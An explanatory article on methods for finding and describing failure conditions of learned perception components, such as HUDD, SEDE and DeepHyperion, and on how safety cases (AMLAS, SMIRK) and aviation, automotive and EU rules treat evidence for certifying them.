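Before developers retrain a model to remove a weakness, or an authority decides to tolerate it, they need to know when it appears. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses someone in 300 of 20,000 test images. An engineer looking through those 300 may notice that many show a low sun, but overlook that most of the missed pedestrians are also far away.

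A description of an edge case is much more useful when it gives the conditions that produce the failure and how far they extend. For example, it might state that a detector misses 60 per cent of pedestrians more than 40 metres away when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. Engineers could then use driving records to estimate how often those conditions arise, and use the car's speed and brakes to work out what harm could follow.

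ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, includes identifying the events that trigger failures, as Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) note in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*. A single failing input is too specific to describe such an event. If a driver-monitoring camera fails when the driver's head is turned by 43 degrees, engineers want to know whether it fails whenever the angle exceeds 40.

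Common failures are not always the most harmful. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, give the example of a sensor that detects children left in cars. Bags in child seats may cause frequent errors, but these are only false alarms. Misjudging where a driver is looking can be more harmful, because the car may not detect that the driver has stopped watching the road. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend assigning a severity to each test failure, so that developers can decide what to test and fix first.

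### Grouping failing images

HUDD, a method from *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), sorts failing images into groups that may share a cause:

1. For each failing image, the program calculates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the network's output. These numbers form a heat map.
2. It measures the distance between every two heat maps.
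3. It puts each image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. It settles on a number of groups beyond which splitting them further would make them only slightly more uniform.
4. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most uniform groups.
5. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common.

If $H_a[i,j]$ is one entry in the heat map for image $a$, the distance between images $a$ and $b$ is

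$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(H_a[i,j]-H_b[i,j]\big)^2}.$$

Photographs of two drivers in different cars may have few similar pixels, but if the network fails on both because one of the driver's eyes is hidden, the photographs' heat maps may be close.

A related method, SAFE, groups images by visual features from a separate network trained on general photographs. An authority could therefore use it even if the supplier does not reveal how the model works.

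Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 variants of these methods on six networks, for tasks such as recognising drowsy drivers. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so that they could check the groups against them. With the best variants, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups captured 96.7 per cent of the causes. The best variants also worked for causes behind fewer than 10 per cent of the failing images.

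In an earlier user study by the same research team, analysts correctly identified each group's cause from five random images. This is plausible, because if 94.3 per cent of a group shares a cause, at least four of five random images will show it 97 per cent of the time. Failures in service may be harder to interpret, since they can have several causes at once or none that a person can see.

A trait that failing inputs share may not be the cause of the failures. Forty failing images may all show a head turned to the left, but the test set may also contain 4,000 other images of heads turned to the left that the network handled correctly. Engineers have to compare failures with successes to find the cause.

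### Turning groups into rules

Fahmy and colleagues make this comparison with a simulator, in a method called SEDE. It starts with a HUDD group of real photographs and carries out four steps:

1. A search program varies the simulator's settings, such as head angle and lamp position, until the simulated images have heat maps like those in the group. It favours varied images, so that they don't all share an irrelevant trait such as blue eyes.
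2. A second search finds similar images on which the network fails.
3. A third search finds a close variant of each failing image that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the settings of the two sets and expresses the difference as inequalities.

A resulting rule might be that the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees.

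The study covered two networks that classify head pose and one that locates facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth. HUDD produced 31 groups of failing photographs. SEDE could not generate suitable images for five groups, so it produced rules for the other 26. For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues then generated 500 new images that fitted it.

| Network | Rules | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that fit a rule |
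|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules. The rules predicted failures on new images, which is good evidence that they describe real weaknesses in the simulator. Some rules are much more informative than others. The network nearly always fails where accuracy falls to 6.2 per cent, but a fall from 87.0 to 79.8 per cent barely identifies an edge case.

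Retraining the three networks with additional images that fit the rules raised their accuracy by an average of 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points, whereas adding the same number of random simulated images lowered accuracy for two of them.

A rule can still contain conditions that don't matter. The rule learner omits any setting that has the same range in failing and successful images. SEDE adds these settings back, using the lowest and highest values among the failing images, because they may be necessary for the failure. But each search uses only 25 images, so a range may be narrow by chance. If the lamp happened to be on the left in all 25, the rule would include that condition, and engineers would underestimate how often the failure occurs. They can check by generating images that violate only the lamp condition. If the network fails just as often, they should delete the condition.

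Engineers then have to estimate exposure, meaning how often the conditions arise together in use. Suppose drivers have their heads turned by more than 60 degrees for 2 per cent of the time, and light comes from above 45 degrees for 10 per cent of the time. If the two conditions are independent, they occur together 0.2 per cent of the time. If drivers tend to turn away from strong light, that figure could be as high as 2 per cent, so engineers need data on how often the conditions occur together.

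### Mapping failures by visible traits

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) searches for failures itself, so it does not need a collection of failing images. It fills a feature map, a grid in which each axis measures a trait that people can recognise.

People choose the traits. For handwritten digits, three of the researchers looked at examples and proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They looked for a calculation for each that matched their ratings. Counting the light pixels worked reasonably well for boldness (correlation 0.67), and measuring the gaps between strokes worked very well for discontinuity (0.90). They dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and found no calculation that matched their ratings.

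The program then makes small changes to the outlines of existing digits and places each new digit in the cell for its traits. If a cell already contains a digit, the program keeps the digit that is closer to making the classifier fail. The search therefore produces failures with many different combinations of traits, instead of many versions of one failure.

The classifier was 99.8 per cent accurate on ordinary test images. Starting from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 misclassified digits in an hour when it mapped digits by boldness and rotation. Two other tools found 111 and 43. The map showed that the classifier was very likely to fail on thin fives that leaned to the left.

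For a simulated car that steers itself along a lane, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures in ten hours, depending on which traits it mapped, while another tool found 5. The resulting descriptions of failures were less useful. A map based on the number of turns and the sharpest bend showed no region where failure was very likely. Such a region appeared when one axis was the car's average position in the lane, but driving close to the edge is a symptom of poor steering. A monitor could use that as a warning, but it would not help an operator decide in advance which roads to avoid.

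DeepHyperion also reports a "misbehaviour probability" for each cell, the share of generated inputs that failed. The map highlights a cell if this share exceeds 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 0.65. The search builds on inputs that are close to failing, so the share does not estimate how often inputs in that cell would fail in use. The search found 7,292 failures in a classifier that is 99.8 per cent accurate, which mainly reflects how intensively it searched.

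In *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024), three successors address limits of the original:

- DeepHyperion-CS concentrates on inputs whose variants have already added to the map. It found failures in more than 200 cells for every pair of digit traits.
- DeepAtash searches for failures in one chosen cell, for example because monitoring has revealed a combination of traits that was rare in the original tests. It found up to 29 times as many failures with the chosen traits as a baseline.
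- DeepTheia uses a neural network to choose the traits, so it needs no experts to define them.

In a survey about DeepTheia, 78 per cent of answers rated images from one cell as more alike than images from different cells. However, people can see that images are alike without being able to name what they share, and they need to name it to write a requirement about it.

### Finding where a model departs from a trusted one

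Developers sometimes have an older model that experts understand and trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding the input on which a new model $f$ differs most from such a reference $f_0$:

$$\max_{x \in C} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big).$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $C$ is the set of all inputs that the model might conceivably receive.

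For decision trees, a program can calculate the maximum exactly. Suppose a bank's old tree gives applicants a 0.1 probability of approval if their debt payments exceed 52 per cent of their income, and 0.8 otherwise. The new tree gives 0.7 to applicants who requested preapproval and 0.3 to everyone else. Only four combinations are possible:

| Debt payments | Preapproval requested | Old tree | New tree | Difference |
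|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 52% | Yes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Above 52% | No | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 52% or less | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 52% or less | No | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These four comparisons cover every possible applicant, and the row with the largest difference is already a readable description of the edge case.

The calculation is also exact for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. If both models are of this kind, the program can look for the largest difference one feature at a time, as long as the features can vary independently:

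$$\max_{x \in C} \sum_j \big(f_j(x_j) - f_{0j}(x_j)\big) = \sum_j \max_{x_j} \big(f_j(x_j) - f_{0j}(x_j)\big).$$

It then finds the minimum in the same way in case the new model differs more in the other direction. For models that combine many trees, the method may give only upper and lower bounds on the maximum. For neural networks, Wei and colleagues offer only a general search and leave specialised methods to future work.

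They tried the method on mortgage and income data, with a decision tree as the reference and an additive model as the new model. In the mortgage data, one large difference concerned applicants with high debts who had requested preapproval, as in the example above. An expert might decide that the old tree was right to reject them. Another large difference occurred in a group where the old tree gave every applicant the same approval probability of 0.652. The new model distinguished between stronger and weaker applicants in this group, so it may be better there. In the income data, they found an odd dip in the new model's score for capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars, which may be an error.

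Wei and colleagues treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger. The experts in their examples are hypothetical, so the study does not show whether real experts would reach these conclusions. The method ignores how likely an input is. This lets it find rare combinations that a random test would miss, but the largest difference may come from a very unlikely input, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 degrees.

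They suggest that manufacturers could use an approved medical device as the reference for an updated version. This could work well for a scoring model based on a few patient measurements. For a network that reads scans, the maximum difference could not be computed exactly, and the largest difference found might involve an image that no scanner would produce.

### Starting from a suspected weakness

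Engineers can also begin with a guess about what might go wrong. Testers of ordinary software do this when they try dividing by zero. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapt the idea to learned components in four steps:

1. Choose a possible weakness and a way to measure how well the test data cover it.
2. Take the measurement, and add test cases if coverage falls short of the target.
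3. Check whether the component performs worse on the new cases. If it does, they have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat the process for other weaknesses.

They tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and one that marks railway tracks in images.

| Component | Change to the images | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | Missed signs | 3.33% | 32.6% |
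| Railway tracks | Artificial fog | Overlap with the correct areas | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway tracks | Random noise | Overlap with the correct areas | 57.89% | below 5% |

The railway test shows how a coverage figure can mislead. The original images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent, but the labels did not include fog. Sahu and Carlan found the weakness only because they asked which kinds of weather were missing from the labels.

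With this method, engineers can describe the condition from the start because they choose it before they create the images. However, the method does not show how far the weakness extends. The stop-sign result covers one kind of artificial snow, so engineers would have to vary the amount of snow to find out when the component starts to fail. The method can also find only weaknesses that someone suspects or that a chosen measure can reveal.

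### Are the generated cases realistic?

A component's failure on a generated image may not matter if that image could never occur. Sahu and Carlan also created images to activate combinations of neurons that were missing from the stop-sign tests, and the component missed 98.33 per cent of the signs in them. This high rate may be due more to the images than to the component. They acknowledge that engineers must check whether artificial cases could occur in the operational design domain.

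Changing an image can also change its correct label. DeepHyperion found that bold fives were hard to recognise when part of the digit closed into a circle, which makes it look like a 6 or a 9. If a person would also read the digit as a 6, the classifier has made no mistake. Developers can ask people to label a random sample of the reported failures. If 60 of 200 sampled images no longer look like fives, about 30 per cent of the reported failures are false.

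In the driver-monitoring study, the networks' accuracy differed widely between real and simulated faces. The landmark network was accurate on 80 per cent of real photographs but 43 per cent of random simulated images. One of the head-pose networks did better on the simulated images, with 87 per cent against 52 per cent on real photographs. SEDE starts from failures on real photographs, which partly answers the criticism. But the 500 images used to check each rule were simulated, and all the real head-pose test photographs showed the same person. A rule may therefore describe a weakness of the network, a peculiarity of the simulator or something about one person's face.

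A simulator also limits what a rule can contain. SEDE found no failing images for one group, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

Defenders of generated cases can reply that these cases show engineers where to collect real data. The argument is strong if the engineers then collect it. For example, after finding that a detector misses stop signs in artificial snow, the engineers could photograph 200 signs in real snow. If the detector misses about a third of those too, they no longer have to rely on the artificial images.

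### Plausible explanations and true ones

An explanation can convince people and still be false. Zohdinasab asked software engineering researchers to judge explanations of errors made by two classifiers, one that labels digits and one that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each error, the researchers saw a feature-map explanation, which listed measured traits such as boldness, and explanations from Integrated Gradients and LIME, two common methods that highlight the pixels or words that most influenced the output. They could choose several explanations or none, and they returned 48 questionnaires covering ten errors each.

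| Explanation chosen as a possible cause | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None of them | 37% | 13% |

Overall, they rejected all three explanations in 28 per cent of cases. The result for digits is especially discouraging because photographs of traffic are far more complicated.

Even the explanations that participants chose may be wrong, because the study measured whether an explanation seemed plausible, not whether it was faithful to what actually influenced the model. For one positive review that the model had classified as negative, Integrated Gradients highlighted the word "stupid", and most participants accepted this as a possible cause. A tester could check this by deleting the word and running the model again. If the model still classified the review as negative, the word alone could not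 explain the error.

Engineers can check whether a description of an edge case gives the right cause. If the description says a detector misses distant pedestrians because the sun is low, they can run the detector on photographs of the same street, with pedestrians at the same distance, taken with the sun low and high. If it misses equally many in both, distance may be the real cause.

This check is just as necessary when a language model writes the description. For example, about a quarter of the weaknesses that the program GH-ESD proposed matched none of the error types that researchers had identified. A fluent description of a group that does not exist could lead developers to collect thousands of useless images.

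There is less evidence about what happens after engineers accept an explanation. The study of image groups tested whether analysts could identify causes, and Zohdinasab's study tested what people found plausible. Neither followed engineers using an explanation to change a requirement or restrict a system.

### From a description to a decision

Suppose engineers have confirmed with real photographs that the pedestrian detector often fails beyond 40 metres when the sun is low and in front of the car. They can now calculate the speeds at which this is dangerous. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car that first detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop in time if it is travelling at 50 km/h, which is moderate braking. At 80 km/h it must brake at 7.4 m/s², which is emergency braking.

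They could therefore limit the car to 50 km/h when the sun is low and in front of it. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its direction of travel, so it does not need to recognise glare in the image. It will sometimes slow down unnecessarily on cloudy days, but this restriction is much more reliable than one that depends on a camera recognising fog.

If the car has to travel faster, the developers can add a requirement, for example that the detector must find 95 per cent of pedestrians between 40 and 80 metres away when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. They then know which training images to collect, and every later version has to pass the same test. Retraining may not be enough, so for bags in child seats, Attaoui and colleagues suggest adding another sensor, such as radar, if retraining with more images of seats that contain objects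 fails.

The engineers should also add the condition to the list of situations for which they report separate error rates, and collect new photographs of it. If the miss rate on the new photographs is 5 per cent instead of 60, the first photographs were probably unusually difficult, and the speed restriction may be unnecessary.

Whoever installs the detector needs this information too. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that developers have no standard way to communicate which tests a model has passed and failed. Model cards, the short documents that describe a model to its users, mostly report results on ordinary test sets. A bus manufacturer that sees only a 1.19 per cent miss rate could install the detector in a bus that travels at 80 km/h into the evening sun.

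## How standards and safety cases combine the evidence

The developers of a braking system may have a miss rate from 200,000 images, results from 25 driving scenarios, a monitor for unfamiliar objects and the minutes of two review meetings. These have no common unit, so the developers can't add them up into a safety score. In a safety case, they use each piece of evidence to support a particular claim, then explain why the claims together show that the system is safe enough.

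### Following one claim through AMLAS

The University of York's method for writing such arguments about learned components is AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and supply an argument template for each. One of their examples concerns a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing:

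| Stage | What developers must show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | From 50 metres away, the component identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing | Hazard analysis of the whole car |
| Requirements | It detects people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | Annotators marked each person's position in the same way | Checks of the dataset |
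| Training | The chosen model meets the requirements on internal test data | Test results and a development log |
| Verification | It also meets them on data its developers have not seen | Tests, proofs or both |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is in the car | Tests of the whole system, monitoring |

At the verification stage, developers may use tests, a proof or both for each requirement, but they have to justify the choice. If they use a proof, they must also explain why the proved property represents the real requirement. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof that a network tolerates pixel changes of up to 0.06 gives the user little information about how well it performs in rain.

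The conclusion depends on every stage of the argument, so the doubts about each stage add up. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of each of three problems: the test result is misleading, the test images do not represent the road, or the required accuracy is too low. The chance that at least one exists could be as high as 15 per cent. More test images would reduce only the chance that the test result is misleading.

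AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car are right, and leaves it to a separate safety process to show that they are. The figure of 0.93 is only an illustration, and the guidance does not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents.

### What SMIRK had to achieve

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that a group of Swedish companies and researchers built to publish a complete safety case for it. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 documents and datasets it calls for. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

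A radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the detection. It consists of a second learned model, which rejects objects unlike those in the training data, and a few fixed rules, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air. The car brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the cage accepts the detection.

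The operational design domain is very easy. It covers a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, someone may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, the driver can do nothing about it. This helps to explain why the limit on false detections is so much stricter than the limit on misses. An independent team tested the component on 208,884 images:

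| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage solved that problem but made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the cage meets every requirement, but SMIRK fails the written requirement for the last row. That requirement says that 99 per cent of sequences must be free of repeated misses, and they compared the result with a limit of 3 per cent instead.

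The limits have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took their 93 per cent limit from the example in AMLAS and checked it in a feasibility study and system tests. Pai's limit for the runway-sign detector, by contrast, comes from a tolerable rate of failures per flight hour.

### A road worker hidden in the average

A more serious problem, which the safety case does not mention, is that most of the additional misses the safety cage caused were of one type of pedestrian. The pedestrians in the verification images are three simulated figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were of the construction worker.

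All three figures walked the same 616 scripted routes, so the worker should appear in about a third of the 87,000 images of pedestrians within 50 metres. SMIRK therefore missed him in roughly 9 per cent of the images that show him, above the limit of 7 per cent. Another requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The cage was trained on images of two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because of his clothing.

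Borg and colleagues did look for a weak group and singled out children, whom the network often missed at long range. They showed that its results for children met the limits within the operational design domain. They reported the worker's results under "male pedestrians", where the increase from 54 to 2,600 misses is easy to overlook among 67,609 images from all distances.

### What each kind of evidence contributed

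Element-wise checks in SMIRK mainly support the other evidence by catching mistakes in the data or code that could invalidate the error rates. Automated checks confirm that every annotated box lies inside its image, and ordinary unit tests cover the Python code.

The error rates are the only evidence of how often the component fails, but they do not support a statistical claim about use on the road. The images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scripted walks by three figures, so they are far from independent. The walks also cover speeds, angles and distances evenly instead of being sampled from an operational profile.

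The tests of the whole system are closer to the safety claim because they show whether the car hits anyone. Borg and colleagues selected 25 of 2,430 possible scenarios, enough to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The researchers counted both as passes because the requirement was only to brake. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, 25 successes would show only that the system fails to brake in less than about 11 per cent of cases.

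There are no proofs in the safety case. Borg and colleagues considered the methods too immature for a network with about 7.5 million parameters.

The safety cage does the monitoring, but it also causes most of the misses within 50 metres. Once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in every later image, so a single mistake can lead to a long run of misses. AMLAS also requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind the evidence. For example, a car approved only for daylight should measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark.

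Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits what they can claim. Nothing appears in a scene unless someone adds it, and the only objects the team added to provoke needless braking were simple shapes such as cones and cubes. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The low rate of false detections is therefore weak evidence about real roads, which have dogs, bins and posters of people.

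### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA has been developing rules for learned components for several years, but the detailed requirements are still proposals. It published the first set, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

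EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may operate with nobody present.

In a September 2026 summary for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an applicant must show that the system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask how the applicant selected and labelled its datasets, whether these are representative, and how verification showed "an appropriate level of performance", generalisation and robustness.

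The summary requires a clear link to the safety assessment instead of giving an error rate, which is reasonable because a rate that is tolerable for a maintenance tool could be disastrous for a landing system. That link is hard to make. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component.

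The EU's Horizon Europe research programme funded a two-year study, MLEAP, to find methods that could supply this evidence, and EASA managed it. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage to aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The conclusions of Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, published in 2024, are sobering:

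- **Representative data.** They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, so experts still have to interpret the results.
- **Generalisation.** Mathematical bounds on how much worse a model performs on new data were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.
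- **Robustness.** Proofs mostly cover small regions around individual inputs. Statistical tests are easier to carry out but need large, well-prepared datasets. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and may be enough only where a failure would do little harm.

An applicant can follow EASA's guidance on representative data carefully and still be unable to show quantitatively that the data are representative. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods, which makes sense as long as the methods cover one another's weaknesses. For example, three measures that rely on the same unrepresentative dataset will share its faults.

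The aviation industry is writing its own standard for developing machine-learning systems. The European body EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324, and the American body SAE will publish it as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

Until the rules are final, authorities can write special conditions, which are requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover. In 2023, EASA said it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The UK CAA wrote its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

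### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

For cars, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working exactly as built, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are not good enough for the situation. As Borg and colleagues describe it, developers test the system in scenarios they know to be hazardous, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely it is that dangerous scenarios remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process.

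ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring, and requires developers to combine the evidence in an assurance argument. Like AMLAS, it has developers derive performance targets from the vehicle's safety requirements and does not set an error rate.

The EU must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules for aircraft and cars, but those requirements do not apply to these sectors directly. Article 108 of the Act sets this out for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the requirements.

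The EU AI Act's duties apply directly to many medical devices. Manufacturers must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. They must also state its accuracy in the instructions. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

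| | Process | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Six stages, each with a written argument | Developers set the target and test it |
| EASA's proposals | Assurance of data, training, verification and monitoring | "Appropriate" level, linked to the safety assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety work from requirements to operation | Developers derive targets from the vehicle's safety requirements |
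| EU AI Act | Risk management, data governance and monitoring | Providers set thresholds in advance and state the accuracy |
| TÜV Austria method | Defined use and a repeatable sampling procedure | Statistical test against a minimum requirement |

All of them call for both, but in most the developers choose the threshold and an authority has to judge whether it is strict enough. A threshold from an example can easily end up in a safety case, as happened with SMIRK.

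### Components that authorities have approved

Medicine has the most approved examples. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic damage and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. The FDA placed it in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without. The FDA therefore had error rates measured on the finished product, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist. Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, is also authorised, but only to assist doctors.

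Road authorities usually approve a whole driving function rather than its individual learned components. In December 2021, Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which can drive on motorways at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else, as long as the driver takes over when prompted. Such an approval shows only that the authority accepted the learned perception in combination with the other sensors, the restricted speed and the driver.

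EASA's September 2026 summary names no approved learned component for aircraft. The runway-sign system has a detailed published safety assessment, but its developers rated a warning failure as only minor. The runway alignment system in the FAA report is hypothetical.

### Certifying the process or the product

An authority can mainly examine how developers built a component or how well the finished component performs. Supporters of the first approach, process certification, can point out that nobody can verify a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour by testing before approval. They can also argue that the reliability of a test result depends on the process behind it. If developers trained on the test images, or annotators overlooked the same signs as the detector, the measured rate will look excellent but mean very little. An inspector who examines the process can discover this, whereas another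 test on the same data would repeat the mistake. In SMIRK, an inspector could have anticipated the problem with construction workers from the list of training figures before anyone ran a test.

Supporters of product certification reply that a good process does not guarantee a good model. Two networks with the same design and training images can disagree on a tenth of new images because they started from different random numbers. The SMIRK team completed every stage of AMLAS, held two formal inspections and had independent testers, yet the component missed too many construction workers. A separate limit on the miss rate for each group would have caught this. A product test also lets an authority assess a component whose supplier keeps its design secret.

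The case for product testing is stronger when the required failure rate is high enough to measure. An authority that can ask for 15,000 independent tests has no good reason to accept a description of the training process instead. But it still needs process evidence to know that the tests were independent, the labels were correct and the operational profile was realistic. For much lower failure rates, neither product testing nor process evidence is enough.

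### Letting the architecture carry the burden

Hawkins and colleagues note that the requirements on a learned component can be less demanding if a component without machine learning can do part of the same job. EASA applies a similar principle to software tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

SMIRK has a conventional radar, but the radar is not a backup, because it cannot brake unless the learned components agree. If $m_1$ is the share of pedestrians that the network misses and $m_2$ the share of the remaining ones that the cage rejects, the system's miss rate is

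$$1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2).$$

Each additional check reduces needless braking but can only increase misses. A backup that can brake by itself reduces misses but increases needless braking, because the car brakes for the false alarms of both channels. If the learned channel misses 3 per cent of pedestrians and an independent backup misses 1 per cent, both miss the same pedestrian only 3 times in 10,000.

This drawback is serious for a radar, because it cannot easily distinguish a pedestrian from a traffic cone. Engineers could let the radar trigger braking for any object, but only at the last moment, when the driver is unlikely to steer around the object. If a car travelling at 70 km/h starts braking at 8 m/s² one second before it would otherwise hit a stationary pedestrian, it still hits them at about 30 km/h. The backup therefore reduces the harm but does not prevent the collision.

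A backup program often has an easier task than the learned component it protects. A learned controller might find the most efficient route for a drone, while a simple conventional program only has to keep the drone above a minimum height and inside a permitted area. Engineers can specify that program exactly and certify it with established methods. Critics of this approach argue that nobody would need a learned component if a conventional program could do its job reliably, which is true of perception tasks such as detecting pedestrians.

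Many systems rely on a person as the backup. Both SMIRK's limit on misses and the minor rating of the runway-sign warning depend on an attentive driver or pilot. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to consider automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system. A driver whose car has braked correctly for years may pay less attention, and a 7 per cent miss rate that seemed tolerable with an alert driver may then be too high.
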